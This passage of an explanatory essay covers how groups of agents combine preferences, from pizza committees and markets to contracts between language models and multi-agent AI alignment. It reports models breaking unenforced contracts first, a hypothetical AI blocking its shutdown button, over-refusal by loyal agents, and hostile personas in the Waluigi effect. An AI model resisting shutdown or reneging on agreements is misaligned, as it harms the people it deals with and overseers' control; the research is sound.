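| Contract | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members like.

The intermediate value theorem extends this argument to longer series of offers. Accepting the first kind of swap more often makes anchovy more likely at the end, and accepting the second kind more often makes it less likely. Because the final probabilities change continuously with these acceptance rates, some combination of rates leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. But both kinds of offer must have some chance of arising. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, nothing can make up for John's loss from the first swap, and he will keep his veto.

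### From a better contract to a weighted sum

David and John can do better than this contract. Here are two others:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept anchovy, accept pepperoni three-quarters of the time | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Accept every swap | 0% | 30% | 70% | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Under either of these contracts, no further change to the acceptance rates can help one member without hurting the other. Every such contract maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the members can randomize between any two contracts, they can reach any weighted average of the two pairs of expected utilities. On a graph with one member's utility on each axis, the attainable pairs therefore form a shape with no dents. A straight line can touch any point on the shape's outer edge without cutting into it, and its slope gives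 the weights.

With equal weights, mushroom scores 3, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5, so the committee accepts every swap and has a complete ranking. If David's utilities count double, mushroom scores 4, and anchovy and pepperoni both score 7. The committee is then indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so it can accept pepperoni three-quarters of the time.

Without randomizing, a group can avoid every option that is worse for all its members than some alternative, and still not maximize any weighted sum of their utilities. Ann and Bob's earlier options give them utilities of 0 and 4, 1 and 1, and 4 and 0. Neither alternative is better for both people than the middle option, but no weights make the middle option the best. A coin toss between the other two gives each person an expected utility of 2, so a group that can toss coins has no reason to choose the middle option.

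Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities by assuming that the group was already coherent. Here the sum follows if the members agree on the odds, can randomize, and take every available joint gain. But the argument doesn't determine the weights. David would rather accept pepperoni three-quarters of the time, while John would rather accept every swap. Soares agreed that utility functions alone can't settle such a conflict. The members also need a shared idea of fairness, such as giving each member a utility halfway between those of their best and worst possible deals.

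### Looking ahead without filling the gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to resist or seek shutdown. If agents with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, this lack of preference might not last. Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the loss in their example occurs because the committee considers one swap at a time and refuses any that it doesn't prefer. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss without ranking anchovy against anything.

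Sami Petersen developed such a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent compares whole plans instead of single steps. It first discards every plan that it likes less than another available plan, and every plan that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not already worse than another remaining plan when it made an earlier choice.

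Suppose one person has the committee's preferences and starts with the mushroom pizza, knowing that both offers will come. She can keep the mushroom pizza, swap it for anchovy and stop, or make both swaps to end up with pepperoni. She rejects the first plan because she prefers pepperoni to mushroom. She can follow either of the others, and the rule doesn't require her to rank them.

Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never takes a course that it can foresee will leave it worse off than another. The result also covers decisions that involve chance, provided the agent reasons backward from the end of its decision tree. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, only free of cycles that include a strict preference.

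He also examined what happens when the agent encounters options it had never considered. These can remove some of its freedom to choose. However, if the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair across classes, at least one option from each class remains open. Mushroom and pepperoni form one class here and anchovy forms another, so pepperoni and anchovy both stay open.

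Wentworth answered that under this rule the agent still completes its preferences, but does so at the very start. It somehow picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. An AI that picked a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might then stop people from pressing it. Another commenter pointed out that the rule can make an agent trade across a gap in its preferences. The person with the mushroom pizza has to accept anchovy at the first offer, although she doesn't prefer it to mushroom, because otherwise she will end up with mushroom.

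Petersen replied that picking one of several acceptable plans doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the same person might choose differently next time. Nor can we treat her as indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni. If she were, adding a free drink to the anchovy pizza would make her choose it, but she might still choose the pepperoni. Petersen added that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements meant to keep an agent from interfering with the button. During the exchange, Wentworth came to think that the main question was whether a gap would remain in the agent's actual trades. Petersen had not yet worked this out for an agent that met all of Thornley's requirements.

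The rule works less well for a committee than for one person. It lets the committee stop at anchovy, which is worse for John than the mushroom pizza he started with, so he has no reason to give up his veto to adopt the rule. David and John could instead keep their vetoes and vote on whole plans. Neither would veto a plan to make both swaps, so they would get the pepperoni pizza without ranking anchovy.

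This also supports part of Wentworth's answer. If the committee can randomize and chooses a plan that no alternative would improve for every member, that plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Before the members sign, several plans may be acceptable, each with its own weights. Once they have committed to one, an outsider can predict their choices by treating them as a single maximizer.

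### Insurance can fix the weights in a market

In 1960, Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone trades at the same prices and supply equals demand, maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he describes the weights as being "in inverse proportion to the marginal utilities of income." The marginal utility of income is the extra utility someone gets from another dollar. It usually falls as people become richer, so richer traders usually have more weight in the sum.

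Alice and Bob's market shows how this works. Taking the logarithms of their earlier utilities leaves their preferences over peppers and mushrooms unchanged:

Alice: 2/3 × ln p + 1/3 × ln m

Bob: 1/3 × ln p + 2/3 × ln m

With these utilities, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A worked model from the software company GAMS (2009) uses utilities of this type and notes that each person's weight is simply their income. If Alice and Bob share 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, the market therefore divides them as follows:

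| Alice's share of the wealth | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 66.7 peppers, 33.3 mushrooms | 33.3 peppers, 66.7 mushrooms |
| Three-quarters | 85.7 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 14.3 peppers, 40 mushrooms |

The allocation in each row maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights differ between rows, so Negishi's result doesn't by itself give the market one lasting utility function. The weights change when wealth moves from Bob to Alice, and the distribution of wealth is the hidden state that Wentworth described.

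Complete markets remove this problem. In such markets, people can trade claims on every possible future event, so they can insure against any change in their wealth. In 1982, George Constantinides showed how to represent such a market by one consumer. He first divides each possible total of goods among the traders to maximize the weighted sum of their utilities. That maximum is the single consumer's utility for the total. He then finds the totals this consumer would choose. The weights still depend on each person's starting wealth, but later events don't change them.

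Insurance would have prevented the path dependence in Alice and Bob's earlier trades. They each began with goods worth 108 peppers, and the price of a mushroom rose and then returned to one pepper by one of two routes. Suppose they agree at the start to divide their combined wealth equally after every price change, and then trade for their favorite mix as before:

| Price of a mushroom, in peppers | Final wealth without the agreement | Final wealth with the agreement |
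|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2, then 4, then 1 | Alice 144, Bob 150 | 151.9 each |
| 1, then 4, then 2, then 1 | Alice 150, Bob 144 | 151.9 each |

With the agreement, they hold about 152 peppers and 152 mushrooms at the end of either price route. On any route, their total holdings depend only on their total wealth and the current price, as a single buyer's would.

On these two routes, Alice and Bob both gain from the agreement, but Bob has to pay first. When the price rises from one pepper to two, his goods are worth 180 peppers and Alice's are worth 144, so he owes her 18. If the price then stayed at two, he would have done better without the agreement.

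Real markets lack insurance against many events. Tirelli and Turner (2008), in *A social welfare function characterizing competitive equilibria of incomplete financial markets*, point out that equilibria no longer maximize an ordinary weighted sum of households' utilities when some financial markets are missing. They describe such equilibria with an amended function that includes both the usual weights and the households' disagreements about what the missing markets would be worth.

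### What keeps members from signing

Members may be unable to agree on an efficient contract if they don't know each other's preferences. John, for example, could exaggerate his dislike of anchovy to get better terms. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that bargaining rules can't always overcome this problem.

Suppose Bob owns something that Alice might buy. Each knows only their own value for it and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1. They should trade whenever Alice's value is higher. One way to make honest reports best for both is to charge Alice the value Bob reports and pay Bob the value Alice reports, so that neither can improve their own price by lying. But someone else then has to cover the difference, which is the whole gain from the trade. This subsidy averages about 17 cents per meeting, including meetings that end without a trade.

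Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary arrangement can bring about every worthwhile trade here without a subsidy. The best unsubsidized arrangement lets Alice and Bob trade only when her value exceeds his by at least 25 cents. They then trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, and lose about 16% of the possible gains. The obstacle arises because Alice and Bob already know their own values when they bargain. An efficient contract would be possible if they could sign it before either of them knew.

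Different beliefs can also prevent an agreement. The pizza contract is good for John only if he expects enough offers of pepperoni. Suppose David thinks the committee will always be offered pepperoni when it has anchovy, but John thinks this will happen only 40% of the time. John then expects to lose 0.1 from the extra anchovy and gain 0.08 from the extra pepperoni, so he refuses. They could still agree if the contract had the committee accept pepperoni 40% of the time instead of 25%, since both would then expect to gain. An efficient contract between people who disagree may also contain a bet, like the one about the color of the cake, so that their weights change as evidence comes in.

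A contract that fixes the weights permanently would have to cover everything that might happen. Nobody can foresee every case, and people also leave out cases they do foresee. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) argues that they may do this deliberately. If a buyer and seller agree on terms for some event, they have less to argue about if it occurs, but those terms also become a reference point, which can make it harder to negotiate in other circumstances. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the members have to bargain again from their current positions, which may imply different weights from the original ones.

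### Contracts between language models

Enforcement is the remaining obstacle, and recent experiments with language models show how much it matters. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four games where each player does best by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In one version, the models could agree on contracts that set payments based on what each player did. Each player proposed a contract, the players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

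The prisoner's dilemma shows how such a contract can work. In the version the models played, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. Of the contracts the models proposed for this game, 81% made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

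Tewolde and colleagues put the average results on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past play | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that chooses moves for players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Enforced contracts | 0.80 |

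The models did not share the gains equally. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The researchers found that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

These games remove most of the other obstacles, since every player knows all the payoffs, there are only a few possible outcomes, and the payments are automatic. The experiment also measured how well the players did in each game, not whether their joint choices across games fit one utility function.

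Contracts are harder to write when players also have to plan a route. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) puts pairs of identical models on a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same color, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip they have left. They can promise to spend their own chips on each other's moves. Without a contract, nothing enforces these promises, and players broke an average of 32% of them.

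With software-enforced contracts, the average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The six models were mostly small or from 2025, so more capable models might write better contracts. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. The stronger player could have demanded something in return for its help, but 49% of the contracts on these boards had each player cover the same number of squares.

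Wyse and colleagues also tried leaving the agreement in ordinary language. Before each move, another language model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with contracts in code. Both kinds of contract covered too few squares on average, so the players had to make further deals. Those with contracts in ordinary language proposed about half as many, and when they turned a deal down, they usually cited the existing contract.

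*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody enforces a contract. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering deal and then carry it out over 11 weeks, while ingredient prices change and some supplies spoil or go missing. The players were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, each told to maximize its own utility.

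The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than having no deal. In the four easier settings, all 9 pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two most uncertain settings, only 3 pairings did so in one and 7 in the other. The models rarely specified what should happen if a delivery fell short. They added such clauses when the researchers prompted them to, but their contracts became only slightly more complete or easier to fulfill.

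To test whether the models would keep to a contract, Sajja and colleagues paired each of them with a program that complied for as long as the other side did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Its average utility was 366, compared with 344 for a customer that honored the contract. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the breaches.

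Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 3% and 13%. When given both instructions, customers lost most of their advantage over the program that complied, and suppliers earned much less than it did. Someone who uses such an agent for a single deal therefore has a financial reason to leave the instructions out.

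## Models of a group agent that does not maximize expected utility

A contract that turns a group into a single maximizer depends on members who report their preferences honestly, foresee what might happen and keep their word. In 2025 Richard Ngo proposed that a group without such members forms a different kind of agent, an idea he calls coalitional agency. In his proposal, the members bargain over a procedure for making decisions, which can then handle cases that nobody foresaw.

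Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. His example is the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, which doesn't require either of them to report a utility. If Ann cuts the cake into two pieces she likes equally, she is sure to get half of its value to her, and Bob has no reason to take the piece he likes less.

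Even this rule rewards honesty only if Ann doesn't know Bob's tastes. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Ann likes both equally but knows that Bob eats only chocolate. She can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and the rest of the cake in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and she gets almost three-quarters of the cake.

### Markets, auctions and random ballots

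Ngo's candidate procedure has three parts. In the first, the group forms its beliefs through a prediction market, where members trade shares that pay $1 if a statement turns out true. A share's price is the group's probability for that statement. If shares in "rain" cost 60 cents and shares in "no rain" cost 50, a member can sell one of each for $1.10 and pay out only $1, so members have a reason to correct contradictory prices.

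The group chooses plans by auction, because members would exaggerate their plans' value if it adopted the plan with the highest reported value. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it brings, so a sensible member won't bid more than the reward it expects. One reader objected that a member might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later.

The group votes on values because no future event will reveal whose values were right. Ngo favors random-ballot voting, an idea he takes from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's work on moral uncertainty. Each member names a favorite option, and the group draws one ballot at random and follows it. Nobody gains by naming an option other than their favorite, because a member's ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then the group does what it says.

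Arrow's theorem covers only rules that return one fixed result for each combination of members' rankings, so it doesn't apply to a group that draws one member's whole ranking at random. This rule, called random ballot, meets a version of each of Arrow's conditions. The group's ranking is always transitive and respects unanimity, the chance that it puts A above B depends only on how many members do, and no member is certain to get their way.

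Avoiding Arrow's theorem doesn't make the group coherent, though. Suppose Ines (ABC), Jonas (BCA) and Kim (CAB) draw one of their rankings at random for each of the trader's three offers. They accept each swap with probability 2/3, so the trader collects the full $90 with probability 8/27, or about 30%. They could prevent this by keeping the first ranking they draw, but then one member would decide everything from then on.

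Random ballots also give members a reason to make deals. Suppose Ann and Bob each value their own favorite at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise at 0.8. If they vote for their favorites, each expects 0.5, so they would both rather agree to vote for the compromise. But if Bob keeps the deal and Ann secretly votes for her favorite, she expects 0.9, so the deal needs enforcement. Ngo likes that random ballots encourage deals, because members who agree on compromises can build larger and larger coalitions. He also notes that members may start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

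He suggests that the group then judge each plan by how closely the probabilities of its outcomes match those from the vote. With Ines, Jonas and Kim, the vote gives each option a probability of one-third. The group would therefore prefer an even lottery among A, B and C to getting any one of them for certain, which an expected-utility maximizer cannot do.

Ngo conjectures that members who bargain over procedures will often settle on something like this combination. He thinks Critch's work on shared machines supports the market part, because the members there also bet their influence on their predictions. Ngo calls the whole proposal vague and tentative.

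One reader objected that two AI systems planning to merge should reject any arrangement that is worse for both than another, and would therefore end up maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, possibly after a coin toss. Ngo replied that the efficient merger may require putting one party in charge and trusting it to keep counting the other's utility. He expects agents to accept some waste to keep some power, as democracies do.

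Another reader suggested that the two systems could build a successor together and check that its code follows the agreed utility function. Ngo thinks this works only if the original systems' utilities are written explicitly in their code, which isn't true of neural networks. Even then, a system could change its own goals before the merger to get better terms, for example by making itself furious whenever it gets too little cake.

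### Geometric rationality

The researcher Scott Garrabrant keeps a single formula for the group's preferences but gives up the independence axiom. His group ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of its members' expected utilities:

G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ

Here EU₁(L) is the first member's expected utility from lottery L. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, and no utility is negative. *unpacking geometric rationality* explains that this is a weighted form of Nash bargaining, in which people choose the option with the highest product of their gains from cooperating.

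Multiplying utilities favors balance, because one low number pulls down the whole product. Suppose Ann gets a share x of a cake, Bob gets the rest, and each values cake in proportion to its size. The product x × (1 − x) is highest when each gets half. A coin toss for the whole cake gives the same product, since each then expects half.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple deciding where to live. Suppose Ann prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California that he would love. With equal weights, we can rank the plans by the product of the couple's expected utilities, using illustrative numbers:

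| Plan | Ann expects | Bob expects | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1.28 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.30 |

If California is not an option, the couple chooses Boston. With an 80% chance of California, Bob already expects to do well, so they agree on Atlanta as the fallback. This violates independence, because mixing both cities with the same chance of California reverses the couple's preference between them. A couple that added up utilities would choose Boston both times.

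Suppose the job falls through and someone offers to switch the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee. If they considered only the remaining options, they would pay for a plan they could have had for free. Garrabrant's couple refuses because Bob accepted Atlanta as his part of a fair agreement. Garrabrant thinks they should refuse even if they had never discussed the fallback, provided they would have agreed to it beforehand. The couple avoids the loss by keeping to its earlier plan, but Bob gets neither the job nor Boston.

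For any one decision, the couple still acts as if maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Their choice fits a sum that weights Ann's utilities about 1.9 times as heavily as Bob's when California is possible, and 1.25 times as heavily when it isn't. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to the utility they expect from the chosen plan. Garrabrant's group therefore does not use one set of weights for every decision.

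Taking logarithms would not turn such a group into an expected-utility maximizer, contrary to what *unpacking geometric rationality* suggests. The logarithms would apply to each member's expected utility, after averaging over the chances. The group would still prefer a coin toss for Diamond's prize to giving it to either person, since the toss scores 1/2 × 1/2 and each sure outcome scores zero.

The product also depends on where each person's utility scale starts. If we subtract 0.3 from all of Ann's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but the couple now prefers Atlanta to Boston by 0.06 to 0.05. Changing her unit would make no difference. A weighted sum has the opposite problem, because it depends on the units but not the zero points. Nash bargaining sets each member's zero at what they would get without a deal, which is harder to define in a larger group because some members might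 leave and cooperate with each other.

One reader argued that Ann and Bob would both do better if Bob compensated Ann for moving. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming they had no efficient way to do this. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary utility function could produce the same choices if it valued Atlanta more highly after a failed job application. This resembles the reply to Diamond that treats the procedure as part of the outcome.

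### Picking a leader at random

A critic of Ngo argued that a coalition of Garrabrant's kind would be unstable, because its members could choose a leader at random and the group would become an ordinary maximizer with the leader's goals. Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is far from efficient. That is true when a good compromise exists, such as one worth 0.8 to both Ann and Bob, since a random leader would give each only 0.5 on average. But if they are dividing a cake and value each piece in proportion to its size, a random leader gives each the same expected value as an even split.

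Ngo accepted that coalitions can collapse, just as democracies sometimes become dictatorships. He thought coalitions have an advantage in the longer run, because countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. Another reader expected this advantage to disappear once AI can do most human work.

Another reader asked what observations could test such a theory. Ngo has acknowledged that coalitional agency needs much more mathematical structure. He suggested asking which arrangements bargaining members would converge on, and under which conditions.

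Ngo thinks which model applies depends on how well the agent can plan. The chess program Stockfish calculates so far ahead that it can safely ignore rules of thumb. An agent that can't plan that well in the real world needs members who can object to a clever plan when their experience suggests it will fail, even if they can't find the flaw. He expects coalitions and utility maximizers to become alike only when planning is nearly perfect, at a level well beyond what he would call superintelligence, though this view isn't yet precise enough to test.

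### Groups and members as the same kind of object

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, such as companies, states and perhaps minds. He requires the theory to represent groups and their members as the same type of object, to be able to describe real situations, and to give its objects something like goals or beliefs. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails the first requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

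The second requirement covers conflicts between a group and its members, including cases where the group becomes more of an agent at their expense. Kulveit would also like to define what it means for a group to be kind to its members. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when people had many separate insights about war and board games but no common mathematics.

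A reviewer of the post offered a test for when a group counts as an agent. A decision shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each player's decision shows intent, because tossing would be the single best choice for someone who wants to match the other player and believes the other will predict and avoid any fixed choice. But the pair controls both coins, so whatever its utility function, some fixed combination of heads and tails is at least as good as tossing. The pair's decision therefore shows no intent, though it can if both players choose heads.

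It is uncertain whether one theory can cover every level. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that the parts of an animal survive or die together, while the members of a group usually don't. Evolution therefore puts more pressure to cooperate on an animal's parts than on a group's members.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a formalism that meets the first of Kulveit's requirements. An agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They take this definition of utility from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents predict what they want and then act to make it happen. They also note that developers train language models to give observed text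 a high log-probability. The framework cannot represent an agent that expects something it dislikes.

The group, like each member, is modeled as a probability distribution over outcomes. Under the logarithmic pooling that Dietrich used for beliefs, the group's probability P(o) for an outcome o is proportional to the product of the members' probabilities Pᵢ(o), each raised to the power of that member's weight. The group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the group produces each outcome with probability P(o) instead of always choosing the one with the highest utility, so it is not an expected-utility maximizer.

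A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow its own:

gainᵢ = sum over all outcomes o of (P(o) − Pᵢ(o)) × ln Pᵢ(o)

Lee and colleagues proved that two different members can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. If member i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the group gives it x, the formula becomes

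gainᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The logarithm is positive if xᵢ is above one-half and negative if it is below, so a member gains only if the group favors that member's preferred outcome more strongly than the member does. But the group's value of ln(x / (1 − x)) is a weighted average of the members' values, so the group can't be more extreme than its most extreme member, and that member loses. For example, members at 90% and 60% with equal weights form a group at 79%. The 90% member loses 0.25 and the 60% member gains 0.08.

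With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose Ann and Bob, with equal weights, have these probabilities for dinner:

| | Pizza | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Bob | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Group | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% |

Pooling raises Ann's and Bob's expected utilities from −0.358 to −0.318 each. Each person nearly rules out the other's second choice, so pooling makes both second choices rare and pizza more likely. But Ann could do better without Bob by having pizza every night, which would give her a utility of ln 0.9, or −0.105. She gains from joining only because the model assumes that, alone, she would sometimes pick soup or salad.

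No such gain is possible if the group takes an ordinary average of its members' probabilities, which amounts to picking a leader at random and letting that person act on their own probabilities. Averaging would give Ann and Bob probabilities of 90% for pizza, 5% for soup and 5% for salad, and would lower each person's expected utility to −0.445. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging makes at least one member worse off unless all the members are identical. This result supports Ngo's reply about random leaders, but only for agents that fit this model.

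Logarithmic pooling doesn't help every group either. If each member is nearly certain of a different outcome, no positive weights let all of them gain. Members who are almost copies of the group also can't generally all gain.

The theory also works only partly when a member is itself made up of parts. If we split Ann into parts that pool to her distribution and divide her weight among them, the group stays the same. But Ann can gain from joining a group while her parts lose. Suppose she has two equally weighted sides, one with probabilities of 49.7% for pizza, 49.7% for soup and 0.6% for salad, and the other with 97.9%, 1.0% and 1.1%. They pool to Ann's probabilities, but when she joins Bob, the first side loses 0.12 and the second loses 0.19.

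### Personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the personas a language model can adopt. Most language models add up scores for each possible next word and convert the totals into probabilities. We can therefore split the scores into parts that add up to the total and describe the model as a logarithmic pool of those parts.

They use this to study the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile behavior out of it. They call the helpful persona Luigi and its opposite Waluigi. In one of their theorems, Luigi's weight rises but the model's overall behavior must stay almost the same. Something then has to cancel Luigi's extra influence, and they conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise.

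The theorem's general inequality doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because cutting the weight of another helpful persona would also cancel the change. If a model had two nearly identical helpful personas, moving weight from one to the other would leave its behavior almost unchanged without involving a hostile one. The paper also considers a special case with one hostile persona, in which no helpful persona loses weight. But the weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi's rises in that case, Waluigi's must fall.

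Another theorem shows that bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can make harmful outputs less likely than strengthening the helpful persona would, for the same small overall change to the model. Bringing out a new persona gives developers another direction in which to adjust the model. If that direction is related to the harmful outputs, the best available adjustment reduces them more. The theorem does not account for what it takes to bring out the hostile persona or the risk that suppressing it fails.

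Lee and colleagues report no experiments on language models. They present their results as a theoretical baseline and use "persona" for a component of the mathematics, which need not match anything identifiable inside a model. They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be produced by pooling any number of different members. So, as with veto committees, no one can tell from a model's behavior alone which members it contains, or whether it contains any.

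## Whether a group of aligned AI agents is aligned

The members of a multi-agent AI system are easier to identify than the personas inside one model, because developers start each agent separately and can read the messages between agents. How far the results on voting, weighted sums and vetoes apply to such a system depends on whether its members have different preferences or beliefs.

### When the theorems apply to AI agents

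Many existing systems run several copies of one model for one user. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of Claude 4. If all the copies rank the possible results in the same coherent way, the group can adopt that ranking. Arrow's theorem still applies to whatever voting rule they use, but the combinations of rankings that would make the group's ranking incoherent never come up.

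Copies of one model can still differ. A single model sometimes makes circular choices, as if it drew a new ranking for each answer, so two copies may disagree about the same two options. Developers also give copies different roles, and a copy told to cut costs may rank plans differently from one told to look for legal risks.

Copies that work on separate parts of a task also learn different things. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares the agent in charge to what economists call a principal, someone who hands work to others without knowing everything they know.

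Differences in information cause less trouble than differences in goals. Mongin's impossibility results apply only when members differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. Copies with the same utilities can average their probabilities, and the group will then respect every preference they all share. They could also tell each other what they have learned.

Majority votes on connected questions are still risky. If three copies read different documents about the contract case, they can reach the same contradictory verdict as the three judges, even though all of them only want to get the answer right.

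Agents that serve different people are much closer to what the theorems assume. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, calls a session multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents. Such agents may have different goals, safety policies and attitudes to risk.

Developers increasingly deploy agents to represent one person in dealings with others. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested whether 13 models stay loyal to that person when the other side pushes back. Under the prompts and training methods it tried, models that leaked less information to the other side also refused more harmless requests.

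The theorems remain just as relevant when these agents are more loyal. If Ines, Jonas and Kim each send a perfectly loyal agent to vote on A, B and C, the agents will reproduce the circular majority.

The meaning of alignment is also less clear for such a group. A group of agents working only for Ines is aligned if it does what she intends, but a group working for all three people can be aligned with them jointly only after someone has decided what they jointly intend. This is the aggregation problem again.

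### Two loyal agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Alice and Bob each send an agent to play the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used to test contracts. Each person gets 2 points if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, the person who sent it gets 3 points and the other gets none.

Alice wants as many points as possible for herself, and her agent wants exactly what she wants. Defecting gets her one more point whatever Bob's agent does, so her agent defects. Bob's agent does the same, and each person gets 1 point when both could have had 2. Both agents are coherent and aligned, and neither has made a mistake.

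Alice and Bob would have been better off with less loyal agents. If each agent cared equally about both people's points, cooperating would always raise the total by one, so both would cooperate.

Alice and Bob lack a way to make a joint choice, such as an enforceable contract. Preference aggregation did not cause this failure, because nobody combined their preferences. They both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so any aggregation rule that meets the Pareto condition would avoid mutual defection.

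Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations like this, in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. They measure four things separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | How closely its preferences match its principal's | How well it does for itself, given what the others do |
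| The agents together | How similar their preferences are | How far they get from the worst equilibrium toward the best possible total |

To measure an agent's alignment, they first put its utilities and its principal's on a common scale, so that the choice of zero point and unit makes no difference. Then

alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two sets of utilities)

The alignment score is 1 if the preferences are the same and 0 if they are exactly opposite. Capability measures how well an agent does given what the others are doing. If it could get anything from 0 to 10 and gets 8, its capability is 0.8.

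Sourbut and colleagues proved that we can fix any three of these measures and still find a game in which the fourth takes any value we like. So even if we know that every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal, we can't infer from that how well the agents will cooperate.

Agents that are each aligned with a different person can together lose almost everything those people could have had. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an agent. They get 99 points each if both agents cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one agent defects, its person gets 100 and the other person gets nothing. Two perfectly aligned and capable agents will both defect, so Alice and Bob will get 1 point each instead of 99.

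Agents with very similar preferences can do just as badly. In the usual form of the traveler's dilemma, another game that Tewolde and colleagues used, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Both want the lower number to be high, so they agree about almost everything. But each player's best reply to any number above 2 is to name one less, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

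These are worst cases. In random games that Sourbut and colleagues simulated, the principals did better on average as any one of the four measures rose. In small games, alignment mattered more than capability, because the agents could coordinate fairly easily.

Larger groups face similar dilemmas. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that competition could also push people's AI assistants toward more aggressive behavior.

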